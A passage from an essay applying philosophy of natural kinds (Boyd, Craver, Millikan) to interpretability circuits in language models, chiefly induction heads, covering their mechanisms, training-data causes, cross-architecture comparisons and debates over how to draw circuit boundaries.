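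Some heads don't fit neatly into either group. One head in Llama-2 had the third-highest token-copying score but also attended to the ends of words. Feucht and colleagues suggest that heads like this may copy the next "thing", whether that is a token or a concept. In OLMo-2, some of the strongest concept-level heads had high token-copying scores earlier in training, so concept-level heads may develop from token-copying ones. The pattern was less clear in Pythia.

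The translation head that Olsson and colleagues described may be one of these mixed cases. It scored 0.85 for prefix matching on random tokens but only 0.20 for copying. Another head they described scored well on both and also recognised categories. They gave the model lines such as "April frog: 0" and "blue pear: 3". The number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. At each new colon, about 65% of the head's attention went to earlier lines of the right category. Olsson and colleagues concluded that the same heads copy both tokens and abstract patterns, whereas Feucht and colleagues found mostly separate heads. Feucht and colleagues' result is better evidence about what is typical, because they scored every head, while the earlier examples were a few striking heads from a model with 1,600.

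### A different partner in GPT-2

Induction heads can also differ in how they find the right token. Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 has a second method, which they call pointer arithmetic. Suppose "Mrs Dalloway" occupies positions 2 and 3, and "Mrs" appears again at position 20. At position 20, an earlier head attends to the first "Mrs" and copies its position, 2. The induction head adds one and attends to position 3.

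In a variant of the standard induction circuit, the first head attends to an earlier copy of the current token instead of the previous token, and its output goes into the induction head's query instead of its keys. The induction head would have the same attention pattern and copy the same token. But ablating the previous-token heads would disable only the standard version, and ablating the duplicate-token heads would disable only the variant.

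Pointer arithmetic works only if heads can copy information about each token's position. GPT-2 makes this possible by adding a position vector to the information that heads can copy, but the models that Olsson and colleagues trained don't. We should therefore check how an unfamiliar model represents position before inferring the partner from the attention pattern. In a standard transformer, a match on random tokens supports the weaker conclusion that some earlier head supplies the missing information.

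### Do induction heads explain few-shot learning?

In-context learning often means few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives a few examples of a task, such as "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:", and the model has to continue with "bad". Olsson and colleagues mention this meaning but chose a broader one, predicting later tokens better, because it doesn't depend on a particular choice of tasks.

That choice matters because a prompt with five short examples may be only 20 or 30 tokens long, while the measure compares the 50th token with the 500th. Anything that already helps a model by the 50th token largely cancels out. The measure also gave nearly the same value for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion weights. The larger model made better use of context, but most of its advantage appeared within the first ten tokens.

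A later comparison suggests that few-shot learning requires more than induction. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) tested the smallest GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, on both tasks. On 60 prompts that only required continuing a repeated sequence, GPT-2 got 95% right and Gemma at least 98%. On 48 simple few-shot prompts, GPT-2 got 73% right and Gemma again at least 98%. These samples are small, but the larger gap on few-shot prompts is hard to explain by induction alone.

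Function vectors are another possible explanation of few-shot learning. Eric Todd and colleagues showed in 2024 that a small set of heads can carry a representation of a task. If researchers add up these heads' outputs on a prompt with examples of antonyms, and insert the sum, called a function vector, while the model reads "good:" with no examples, the model may answer "bad". Yin and Steinhardt (2025) reported that such heads matter more than induction heads for few-shot learning.

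Identifying exactly which heads are function-vector heads is harder. Adler and colleagues compared two ways of choosing ten of them in Gemma-2-2B and found that the methods agreed on only two or three for each task. Neither method was consistently better at making the model perform the task. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, the two methods agreed on four to seven.

The claim that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning therefore holds up best where the original evidence was strongest, in small attention-only models and for improvements in prediction over a long text. It now looks doubtful as an explanation of few-shot learning in larger models. Researchers can no longer infer an important property they had hoped to infer from finding induction heads, but this doesn't count against induction heads as a natural kind.

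### Finding induction heads without looking for them

A grouping is more convincing if it also shows up in the results of a method that doesn't use its definition. Adler and colleagues developed such a method. From about 2 million tokens of web text, they calculated how much attention each head gives, on average, from one token to another. They used these averages to predict the head's output from the tokens in a text, regardless of order. The head's score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between its predicted and actual outputs. A score near zero means that the head behaves as its averages predict, and a high score means that its output depends on the particular context.

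They ranked all 208 heads of Gemma-2-2B in this way. The head with the highest score on the usual induction test, 0.94, came third. Three others in the top fifteen scored between 0.33 and 0.37. The remaining eleven scored below 0.1, including the top two, which scored zero. Across all heads, the correlation between the ranking measure and the induction score was 0.45.

The method picks out induction heads, but also many other heads that depend on context in different ways. Even this success depends on the averaging method. To rank the heads, Adler and colleagues averaged each head's outputs over all occurrences of a token and then compared the result with the prediction. When they instead compared the two at each occurrence, the strongest induction head dropped to 203rd. Ordinary text contains few long repetitions, so the head does little most of the time.

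The team had already surveyed GPT-2, so their findings about its induction heads can be checked against Gemma. In GPT-2, three induction heads ranked among the top twenty of 144 heads, while the previous-token heads that feed them ranked near the bottom. Adler and colleagues suggest this is because a previous-token head does the same thing at every position, so averages predict it well, whereas an induction head has to find something specific to the text. In Gemma, the strongest induction head again ranked near the top, but none of the fifteen lowest heads attended strongly to the previous token.

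They also divided each head's score into a part due to unusual attention and a part due to unusual content at the tokens it attended to. In GPT-2, unusual attention was the larger part for all three induction heads. In Gemma, it was the larger part for the strongest induction head and one other, but not for the remaining two, so a generalisation from GPT-2 would have held for two of the four. The sample is small, and the two exceptions had much lower induction scores than the GPT-2 heads, but claims about natural kinds need comparisons like this one.

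The method better supports the link with timing. In a Pythia model with 160 million weights, the ranking measure had no detectable correlation with induction scores during the first 256 training steps. The correlation rose to 0.71 at about the time induction heads form, after roughly 2 billion tokens, then fell somewhat as other heads also began to depend on context.

### One kind, a genus or several kinds

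If token-level and concept-level heads had nothing important in common, "induction head" would be another case like "jade". The two scores are uncorrelated, the heads attend to different tokens, and removing them harms different tasks. But some heads do both jobs, and some in OLMo-2 seem to change from one type to the other during training. Boyd's account allows for such intermediate cases.

It may be better to treat induction heads as a genus with several species. Lions and tigers belong to one genus, and knowing only that an animal belongs to it is enough to infer that it eats meat. A broad definition of an induction head could cover any head that finds something similar earlier in the text and copies what came next. But so far researchers can infer little else about a head from its membership in this group, so the genus does poorly on Mill's test. They don't yet know, for example, whether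 concept-level heads generally form at the same time as token-level ones or depend on similar partners.

Token-level induction heads are better candidates for a natural kind. If a head in a standard transformer matches repeated random tokens, we can reasonably expect that it copies them, that it depends on an earlier head, that it formed early in training, and that removing it along with similar heads would impair the model's copying of nonsense. None of these properties follows from the attention pattern alone. The main weakness is that researchers established them in different sets of models, and removing the heads gave unclear results in one of the four models that Feucht and colleagues tested.

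There is therefore a good case that induction heads form a natural kind, if the term means heads that copy individual tokens. The kind would have vague boundaries and some internal variation, and the two possible partners in GPT-2 might justify dividing it further. It is still unknown whether that division is necessary in larger models, because nobody has traced the partners there as thoroughly as in two-layer models.

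## What causes the same circuits to be learned again

The argument for expecting a known circuit in an unfamiliar model depends on a common cause that makes the circuit's properties occur together. For Gabor-like filters, the statistics of photographs are a good candidate, because when researchers changed those statistics, the frequency profile of the first layer also changed. Researchers know less about what produces curve detectors. Most of the evidence about causes concerns induction heads.

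The five main candidate causes are the training data, the objective, the architecture, the course of training, and descent from a shared parent model. Several may be necessary at once, so evidence for one is rarely evidence against another.

### Repetition in the training data

If repeated text causes induction heads, models trained on less repetitive text should have weaker ones, or none. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small transformers on a billion tokens of web text and varied the share of passages that contained a repeated pair of tokens. With fewer such passages, the strongest induction head was weaker. When only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

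They then separated two aspects of repetition. Suppose A appeared earlier in a text, followed by B, and A has now appeared again. The frequency, f, is the share of tokens at which this happens. The reliability, r, is how often B then follows A again. Aoyama and colleagues generated text from the token-pair statistics of real web pages, set f and r to chosen values, and trained a model on each of 60 combinations. Their fitted boundary between models with and without induction heads was

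r = 0.156 × f^(−0.378)

When the frequency f is 0.1, the boundary for forming induction heads is at a reliability r of about 0.37. When f is 0.01, the boundary rises to about 0.89. Reliability mattered more than frequency. Induction heads formed with f at 0.1 and r at 0.9 but not with the two values swapped, although 9% of tokens complete a repeated pair in both cases.

The same study found that the training settings determine when induction heads form. If each update uses B passages of C tokens, the heads begin to form after roughly

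N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

tokens. With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, N is about 46 million. With 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, it is about 820 million. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, and the size of the model made no significant difference. So when induction heads form at about the same point in many models, this may be partly because the developers chose similar settings.

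Aoyama and colleagues altered the text as a whole. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, instead looked for the individual training examples that build induction heads. For each example z, they estimated how much a head's induction score S would change if z counted slightly more in training:

I(z) = −∇Sᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Training on an example z moves the head's weights in the direction −∇L(z), which reduces the loss on z. I(z) is large if that movement also raises S, after an adjustment (H⁻¹) for how sharply the loss curves. The examples with the highest I(z) were very repetitive, and included XML, LaTeX, database records and a string of nonsense that repeated "Aczg".

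I(z) is an estimate, so Chen and colleagues checked it by retraining four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million weights. Removing the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the induction heads. Duplicating those examples made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random examples had little effect.

However, the models with missing examples and the models with extra ones eventually reached similar induction scores. The scores also kept rising when the team ignored a random 95% of the examples for part of training. Chen and colleagues conclude that induction heads are a "collective property" of the training data, so no small set of documents is responsible. This helps people make predictions about a model whose training data is secret, because the developer is unlikely to have removed repetition from nearly all of it.

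The influential examples were also largely the same for different induction heads. Examples chosen for their effect on one induction head affected the others about ten times as much as they affected heads of other types. This is direct evidence that induction heads have a common cause, at least within one model. There is also some evidence across models, because artificial text based on patterns from the smallest model's influential examples raised induction scores by about 10% to 16% in all four model sizes.

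Training data can also make induction heads differ from each other. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied a two-layer model with two induction heads. They measured how much small changes to each head's weights increased the model's errors. Over training, this measure followed similar curves for heads of the same type. But one induction head mattered more for code, and ablating it mostly harmed predictions of repeated punctuation and symbols.

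### Why predicting the next token rewards copying

A language model's loss falls when it gives the correct token a higher probability. Suppose a model would normally give B a probability of b, but could learn from the repetition that the real chance is r. Its average loss at such points would fall by

r ln(r/b) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − b))

and multiplying this by f gives the saving per token of text. If b is 0.01, the saving is about 0.38 when f is 0.1 and r is 0.9, but only about 0.13 when the two values are swapped. This may be why reliability matters more than frequency, since a few dependable repetitions are worth more to the model than many undependable ones.

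The value of copying can't be the whole explanation, though. Aoyama and colleagues also tried artificial languages in which each token was independent of the one before, apart from the repetitions they added. Even with f and r both at 0.9, where copying would have been very useful, no head developed the usual attention pattern, although other measures showed some induction-like behaviour. They suggest that a model may not learn to use earlier tokens at all if neighbouring tokens are unrelated.

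To test directly whether induction heads form because the objective rewards copying, researchers could keep the text and architecture the same but remove that reward, perhaps by ignoring the loss on every token that completes a repetition. If induction heads still formed, the reward for copying would not be their cause.

Induction heads can form without training on human language, as long as matching and copying reduce the loss. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each sequence showed two characters with their labels, then repeated one of the characters. The labels were random in every sequence, so the model had to find the matching character and copy its label. Induction heads formed, and the model got 99.99% of the labels right. According to a summary by Aoyama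 and colleagues, Edelman and colleagues also found induction heads in models trained on strings of a few symbols whose transition probabilities kept changing.

### What the architecture contributes

Olsson and colleagues had already removed the need for a previous-token head by changing how attention computes its keys. Mamba, a type of language model with no attention heads, is a much larger change. Each layer summarises the text so far in a state that it updates with every token. A short convolution also mixes each token with the three before it.

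In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared a 130-million-parameter Mamba model with a Pythia model of similar size. To find out how Mamba predicts B after A B … A, they replaced its activity along one path at a time with activity from a text with a different A or B, and measured how much the prediction changed. The state in layer 17 of 24 had the largest effect. The convolution combined A with B, and the model wrote the combination into this state one position after B. The model retrieved it at the second A.

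In a transformer, the previous-token head combines A and B at B's own position. Mamba uses a convolution instead and stores the pair one position later, but the abstract algorithm is the same. Wang and colleagues don't know why Mamba waits, and they compared the circuits only qualitatively.

They also used sparse autoencoders to match features between the models. On average, the best match for a Pythia feature had a correlation of 0.74 in Mamba and 0.76 in another Pythia model with a different seed. Changing the architecture therefore made little more difference than changing the seed. But the closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, and the two models had the same tokenizer and training data.

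*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports less encouraging results for Mamba and transformer circuits. Their activation similarity was 0.78, but their functional similarity was only 0.23, and only 5% of features were transferable. These results don't contradict Wang and colleagues' correlations, because the measures are different. Two features can be active on the same texts but do different things.

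Smaller changes to attention might affect where a circuit forms. DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention to save memory. In each layer, it stores one compressed vector per token and uses it to compute the values and most of the keys for all the heads. S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained a 24-layer model of this kind and found all five of its induction heads in layer 12. They suggest that the shared vector makes it efficient for induction heads to form in one layer.

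That may be right, but they had one model, one seed and no ordinary transformer trained the same way. The highest induction score was only 0.25, and they measured it on simple stories instead of repeated random tokens, so another test might have picked out different heads. To show that the compression is responsible, researchers would need to train matched models with and without it, using several seeds.

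Another result from the same model may be more useful for predicting how an induction head works. A simple classifier identified the token from the compressed vector in layer 12 about 73% of the time, but it identified which sixteenth of the passage the token came from only 22% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Pointer arithmetic, the second method that GPT-2 may use for induction, depends on heads copying positions. If the compressed vector generally carries little information about position, induction heads in models of this type probably depend on previous-token heads instead.

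### How training assembles the parts

An induction circuit has several parts that are of little use alone. Singh and colleagues divided it into three: recording the previous token, matching the current token with that record, and copying the answer. They fixed some parts in their finished state from the start of training and let the others learn. When all three parts had to learn, the loss stayed level for a long time and then dropped suddenly. When only the copying part or only the matching part had to learn, the loss fell much more smoothly.

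In a simple model of a circuit with three parts, each part learns slowly until the others have started to work. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the parts, and let the loss be ½(1 − abc)². Then a grows at a rate proportional to (1 − abc)bc. This is about 0.01 when all three strengths are 0.1. If a is 0.1 but b and c are already 1, it is 0.9, so a grows about 90 times as fast.

Matching and copying occur together, even though they use separate weights, partly because improving one makes the other more useful, so training strengthens it faster. In Boyd's terms, the properties favour each other.

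The parts can also respond to different features of the data. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, adding more types of character slowed matching, while adding more labels slowed copying. Both changes delayed the whole circuit, so measuring only when induction heads appeared wouldn't have shown which part caused the delay.

Evidence conflicts on how regular the timing is. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten seeds for each of five sizes of Pythia model. One prompt ran from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 8, and the model had to continue with 9. Models with different seeds first got this right at widely varying points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and some of the smaller ones never did.

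Baherwani and colleagues also took a model's attention patterns from just after it gained an ability and imposed them on the same model from just before. Doing this for the 16 most important heads recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier model had mainly been missing these attention patterns.

This result's apparent conflict with Trott, who found very similar timing across Pythia seeds, and with Aoyama and colleagues, who found that model size didn't matter, may come from a difference in what was measured. Trott and Aoyama's team measured when heads started to show an attention pattern, while Baherwani's team measured when one answer became more likely than every other token. A head could form at a similar time in each run and still take a variable amount of time to outweigh the model's other predictions. If so, it is safer to predict that a circuit will be present than that the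 model will have a particular ability that depends on it.

### Descent and shared data

Fine-tuned models usually inherit their parent's circuits, so two models may have the same circuit because one descends from the other or both descend from a third. To test whether descent explains a similarity, researchers could retrain one of the models from new random weights. If the similarity disappears, the original model probably inherited the circuit.

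A quicker test uses arbitrary details of a network, such as how its heads are numbered. Suppose two models each have three induction heads, one in each of the same three layers, and each layer has 12 heads. If the models were trained separately, the chance that all three heads also have the same numbers within their layers is 1/12³, or 1 in 1,728. A head's position can therefore be good evidence of where the head came from.

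Distillation, in which a developer trains a student network to imitate a teacher network's outputs, is a less clear case. Unless the student starts from the teacher's weights, it has to learn its own circuits, and it could produce similar outputs in a different way. Finding a circuit in the teacher is therefore weaker evidence about the student than about a fine-tuned copy of the teacher.

Models can also be less independent than they look, even when nobody copied weights from one to another. The Mamba and Pythia models that Wang and colleagues compared both learned from the Pile, a public collection of text. Trott, Baherwani's team and Chen's team all used Pythia models too, so their experiments are not three independent samples of how language models develop.

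By a standard formula, n models whose results have an average correlation of ρ are about as informative as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models when estimating how common a circuit is. With 20 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two. Nobody knows the value of ρ for induction heads, but adding models from the same family won't help much.

### Homology and analogy

Biologists distinguish similarities due to common ancestry from similarities that evolved separately. The arm of a human and the flipper of a whale are homologous, because both come from the forelimb of a common ancestor. The camera-like eyes of an octopus and a human are analogous, because the two lineages evolved them independently.

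We can expect homologous structures to share details that have nothing to do with function, such as the arrangement of bones in a whale's flipper, but analogous structures to share mainly what the task requires. Human and octopus eyes, which are analogous, both need a lens to form an image, but human eyes have a blind spot where the nerve fibres pass through the retina, and octopus eyes don't.

The philosopher Paul Griffiths argued in 1999 that groups defined by common ancestry can be natural kinds, because inherited features tend to persist unless something changes them. In the same year, Ruth Millikan described historical kinds, whose members are alike because of their history. They may have been copied from one another or from a common original, or shaped by the same historical environment. She contrasted these with kinds such as gold, whose members are alike wherever they occur because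 of their own nature. Neither philosopher was writing about neural networks.

If we apply the distinction between homology and analogy to networks, an induction head in a fine-tuned model would be homologous to the same head in its parent. Induction heads in separately trained transformers are analogous as circuits, but they are built from attention heads, whose design engineers copied from earlier models. Similarly, bird and bat wings evolved separately as wings but from the same ancestral forelimb. Because transformers share attention heads, we can expect a previous-token head in another transformer but not in Mamba, which has none.

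Suppose researchers have found an induction head in one transformer. What they can expect elsewhere depends on how the other model is related to it:

| Property | In a fine-tuned copy | In a separately trained transformer | In a Mamba model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some component copies repeated tokens | Yes, unless fine-tuning removed it | Yes, if copying was useful enough in training | Probably, but without an attention head |
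| It depends on a previous-token head | Yes, if the original does | Probably | No |
| It has the same layer and head number | Yes | Only by chance | Not applicable |
| It specialises in code | Probably, if the original does | Only if the data favours it | Unknown |

Millikan's definition may also cover language models that were trained separately, without copying weights, since most of them learn from text on the web. That shared environment would then partly explain why their induction heads are similar. But induction heads also formed in Singh and colleagues' models, which were trained on images with random labels, so the cause isn't tied to one body of text. It seems closer to a recurring problem that gradual training tends to solve in the same way, much as the lens evolved more than once.

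### Whether anything keeps the circuits in place

A network's weights no longer change once training ends, so nothing corrects its circuits in the way that homeostasis strictly requires. Circuits in different networks may be alike only because the same process produced them, like coins stamped by the same die.

Something closer to correction could happen during training. When Chen and colleagues delayed or accelerated induction heads by changing the data, the heads still ended up with similar scores. Biologists use the term "homeorhesis" for development that returns to its usual course after a disturbance, and Serpico and Guala apply it to natural kinds. The term fits this result better than "homeostasis", although the scores may have ended up similar because both sets of models were approaching the same maximum.

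Singh and colleagues' model had eight heads in its second layer, and removing the strongest one after training lowered accuracy by only about 1%, because the other heads could already do the same job. The team also trained the network with only one of the eight heads active, and whichever head they chose learned the task. The circuit can therefore form in several places, but neither result shows that a network would rebuild it after losing it.

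The nearest thing to active maintenance is compensation among heads. In a language model with 160 million weights, some heads became stronger during training as others became weaker. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) describes a more general pattern, in which a circuit's algorithm stays the same while the components that carry it out change, a little like a body replacing its cells.

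But we can conclude very little from the compensation, which was observed in only one model. Nobody has shown that the heads became stronger because the others became weaker. The causation may run the other way, or something else in training may have changed both. There is also some evidence in the other direction. Singh and colleagues found in earlier work that in-context learning can disappear if training continues for long enough, so the conditions that produce an ability don't always preserve it.

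Boyd's account doesn't require active correction, so induction heads could still be one of his kinds if the same causes reliably produce them. The experiments on repetition and on the interacting parts make this plausible for transformers trained on ordinary text. To test whether training also maintains the circuit, researchers could disable a model's strongest induction head halfway through training and then continue training. If the remaining heads became stronger than they did in an otherwise identical undamaged run, that would be good evidence that training compensates for the loss.

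## Whether the world or the researcher's interests draws the boundaries

Boyd answered Hacking by arguing that causes, not people, hold the members of a kind together. This answer works only if people don't have to decide which causes count. *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (Craver, 2009) argues that people do have to decide which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. If Craver is right, scientists can't use Boyd's account as a neutral way to settle disagreements about classification.

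The account seems to provide a simple rule, under which psychiatrists should split schizophrenia into two disorders if they find that two kinds of mechanism underlie it, and combine major and minor depression if one kind underlies both. As Onishi and Serpico explain, the rule gives objective results only if there is an objective way to tell when mechanisms are of the same kind. Craver wasn't writing about neural networks, but each of his points applies to induction heads.

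### Sorting by training or by wiring

Classifications by history and by underlying mechanism will differ when several histories lead to the same mechanism or one history leads to several mechanisms. In Onishi and Serpico's examples, people can catch HIV in different ways and develop the same illness, whereas late-stage syphilis can take quite different forms.

The same thing happens with the copying circuits described so far:

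| Model | Likely cause in training | Wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer transformer trained on text | Repetition in text | A previous-token head supplies the induction head |
| Two-layer transformer trained on images with random labels | Repeated images and labels | A previous-token head supplies the induction head |
| GPT-2, where it uses pointer arithmetic | Repetition in text | A duplicate-token head supplies the induction head |
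| Mamba | Repetition in text | A convolution and a stored state |

Sorting the models by cause groups the three trained on text and leaves out the image model, while sorting by wiring groups the image model with the two-layer text model and separates both from Mamba and the GPT-2 variant. A researcher who wants to know whether a model whose internals haven't been examined can copy should sort by cause, and one who wants to disable the copying should sort by wiring.

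A defender of Boyd can reply that a kind may have several sustaining causes, so researchers don't have to choose one. This reply works when the causes act together, as repetition in the text and the mutually reinforcing parts of the circuit do during training, but not when grouping the same circuits by one cause gives different groups than grouping them by another.

### How alike two mechanisms must be

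Token-level and concept-level induction heads are one type of mechanism under the description "finds something similar earlier in the text and copies what came next", but two types if the description also specifies whether a head copies tokens or meanings. If the description is detailed enough, every head is its own type. Onishi and Serpico quote the philosopher Benjamin Jantzen's point that inference within a kind then becomes trivial, since there are no other members to infer anything about.

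Craver argues that we can't stop the splitting by counting only differences that affect what the mechanism does, because any detectable difference has some effect. He adds that people who call an effect too small to matter are already relying on their interests. This seems right. If one head raises a token's logit by 3.00 and another by 3.01, nobody would put them in separate kinds, but only because nobody has a use for the distinction.

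Researchers still have to make choices when an algorithm draws the boundaries. Onishi and Serpico discuss programs that extract large-scale causes from fine-grained data, and note that somebody has to choose the settings. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes "feature splitting", in which researchers find more or fewer features in a network depending on how they set up the autoencoder, with no principled way to choose between the results.

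Jantzen's own proposal is to define a kind by the changes that make no difference to its members. This has some appeal for attention heads, because it would separate token-level induction heads, which keep working if someone replaces every word with nonsense, from concept-level heads, which largely stop. But Onishi and Serpico point out that people differ in which of many substances they are allergic to, and if every such difference counted, each person would be a separate kind. Researchers therefore have to choose which changes to test, for heads as well as for people.

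De Canson accepts that there is a choice of level but denies that it is a problem. In relapsing-remitting multiple sclerosis, certain immune cells repair part of the damaged myelin, so symptoms sometimes ease. In the primary-progressive form, this repair never happens. Doctors count these as one disease or two depending on whether the difference matters for the case at hand, and they don't need to decide which view is correct.

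That is a good reply when one grouping subdivides another, as with the two forms of multiple sclerosis or the two types of induction head. It doesn't cover the choice between training and wiring, because neither grouping subdivides the other. De Canson avoids that choice by defining a disease by its underlying mechanism, which makes sense in medicine because doctors have to treat whatever is making the patient ill now.

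### Where the mechanism ends

Suppose one previous-token head supplies three induction heads. A researcher could count one mechanism with four parts, three mechanisms that share a part, or three single-head mechanisms that receive the same input. This choice could substantially change the totals in a survey of many models.

The choice of boundary also affects what counts as a discovery. Researchers can discover that an induction head depends on a previous-token head only if their definition of the mechanism doesn't already include that head. A wider boundary therefore makes the kind look more unified but leaves less to predict.

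De Canson faces the same question about multiple sclerosis. The disease's mechanism might begin when T cells bind to myelin or with whatever makes them do so, and it might end with impaired nerve signals or with the bladder problems that follow. De Canson answers that philosophers already have several theories of what makes something part of a mechanism, but doesn't choose one.

One of those theories, from Craver's earlier work, holds roughly that a component belongs to a mechanism if changing the component changes what the whole does, and changing what the whole does also changes the component. This test gives a fairly clear result for copying. An induction head passes in both directions, since ablating it impairs copying and its attention changes when the text starts to repeat. Ablating the previous-token head also impairs copying, but that head attends to the preceding token whether or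 not anything repeats, so under this test it counts as an input to the mechanism rather than a component.

But this answer assumes that copying is the activity of the whole mechanism. If the activity is instead recording which token followed which, the previous-token head is the main part. Craver holds that a mechanism is always a mechanism for something, and that without purposes "there is no principle for dividing the organism into working parts". So we can use a theory of parts to draw the boundary only after someone has chosen what to explain.

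### Many circuits that pass the same tests

This would matter little if researchers who agreed on a question always found the same circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether they would in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". These methods have different intermediate steps, so it seems reasonable to ask which one a network uses.

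The team's first strategy was to find circuits and then interpret them. They listed every circuit in the network, ran each one with everything else removed, and kept the 85 that made no errors. They then looked for ways to read each neuron's activity as the output of a logic gate, such as AND or OR, so that the readings were consistent from layer to layer. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

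In the other strategy, researchers start with an algorithm and search for neurons that carry out its steps. To check a match, they change an intermediate value in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and compare the outputs. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms on the XOR network and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks generally had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell as networks were trained to compute more logic gates at once, up to about four. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and a set of neurons, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The team also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 working circuits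 in its last few layers alone.

Redundancy could account for some of these numbers. If any one of three neurons can carry out a step, and the extra ones do no harm, all seven combinations of one or more of them will pass the test. With ten such neurons, there are 1,023 combinations. Also, a circuit that can do the job when run alone may not be doing it in the intact network.

Stricter tests might therefore exclude many of the candidates. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all the network's internal states and give a causal reason for leaving any component out. They doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would be enough, because rejecting a completely different explanation for having one extra node seems arbitrary. It is unclear how far results from such tiny networks apply to language models.

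This problem differs from Craver's. Méloux and colleagues kept the behaviour and the criteria the same, so a difference in interests can't explain why so many incompatible explanations met the criteria.

### Circuits that change with the inputs

A discovered circuit can also depend on the examples that researchers use to find it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied this in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. They used a task close to induction, in which the model reads a sequence such as A B C D … A B C and has to continue with D. They divided the vocabulary into four bands, from rare to common, and added a fifth condition that sampled tokens according to their frequency. They then searched for circuits with a program called ACDC, which repeatedly removes the connections that least affect the output. Three runs in each condition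 for each model gave 75 circuits.

The circuits for different bands contained different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. These differences don't show that the models copy rare and common tokens by different mechanisms, because connections that ACDC found in only one band generally helped with the others too. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated runs within the same band also produced different circuits, so the search itself caused much of the variation.

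To check that their method could detect a real difference, the team trained small transformers on a task in which one cue meant "copy from the prompt" and another meant "ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer". Here the circuits differed in what they did as well as in their connections. The method could still miss very small differences in the copying task, or differences between positions in the text.

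A circuit's measured accuracy also depended on where the team drew its boundary. In one test they kept only the connections that ACDC had selected. In another they also kept every other outgoing connection from the components where those connections began. The second rule raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, although both versions could be called the same circuit.

These results count against treating the exact list of connections as the mechanism. A realist can accept them more easily, because the core stayed much the same and experiments could show which differences didn't matter. If two searches of one model give different lists, different lists from two models are poor evidence of different mechanisms. Testing whether the corresponding parts do the same thing would be a better way to compare models.

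### Conventionalism, realism and pluralism

The most radical form of conventionalism holds that nothing in the world constrains how people group things. De Canson's example of such a grouping is weeds, which are whatever plants we dislike. The best argument for conventionalism about circuits is that every rule for sorting them has needed a human choice, and settling one choice tends to reveal another. Some of these choices may still be better than others. As de Canson points out, nobody can make cardiovascular disease and multiple sclerosis one disease by deciding to, because no single mechanism underlies just those two.

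Boyd's realism rests on his accommodation thesis, that categories predict well only if they fit the causal structure of the world. Researchers can select heads by their attention pattern and then find that most of them also copy. That would be a strange coincidence if "induction head" were only a convention.

This realism already gives researchers' interests some role. According to *Emotions, concepts and the indeterminacy of natural kinds* (Taylor, 2018), Boyd required the properties in a cluster to matter to the science that studies them, and a grouping can be a kind for one discipline but not for another. So Boyd and Craver disagree less about whether interests play a part than about how much choice remains in drawing boundaries once a science has settled what it is trying to explain.

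Pluralists think there are many real ways to divide things up. The philosopher John Dupré calls his version "promiscuous realism". A botanist and a cook may sort the same plants differently, and each classification can reflect real differences between the plants. In *Natural kinds in evolution and systematics*, Brigandt similarly argues that treating a species as a kind is compatible with treating it as a single large individual, and that which account is better to use depends on what a biologist wants to know.

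Williams and colleagues apply pluralism to neural networks and criticise the search for a "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the real one. Williams and colleagues think researchers should likewise judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

Pluralism fits scientific practice well, but researchers can also use it to excuse bad methods. When two autoencoders find different features in the same network, each set may suit a different purpose, or one autoencoder may be worse. A pluralist should be able to name something each set does better than the other.

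### When there may be no answer

Taylor argues that it is sometimes indeterminate whether a group is a natural kind. Boyd's account requires members to share a "large" number of properties, but "large" is vague. The account also doesn't specify how finely to describe those properties or how finely to divide the mechanisms that produce them.

One of Taylor's examples is concepts, as psychologists study them. Weiskopf thinks they form a kind, partly because they can all combine, as "wooden" and "spoon" do, and because people store them all in long-term memory. The philosopher Edouard Machery replies that different types of concept probably combine in different ways and follow different storage rules. Both rely on much the same theory of kinds but apply it at different levels of detail, so the theory can't determine which of them is right.

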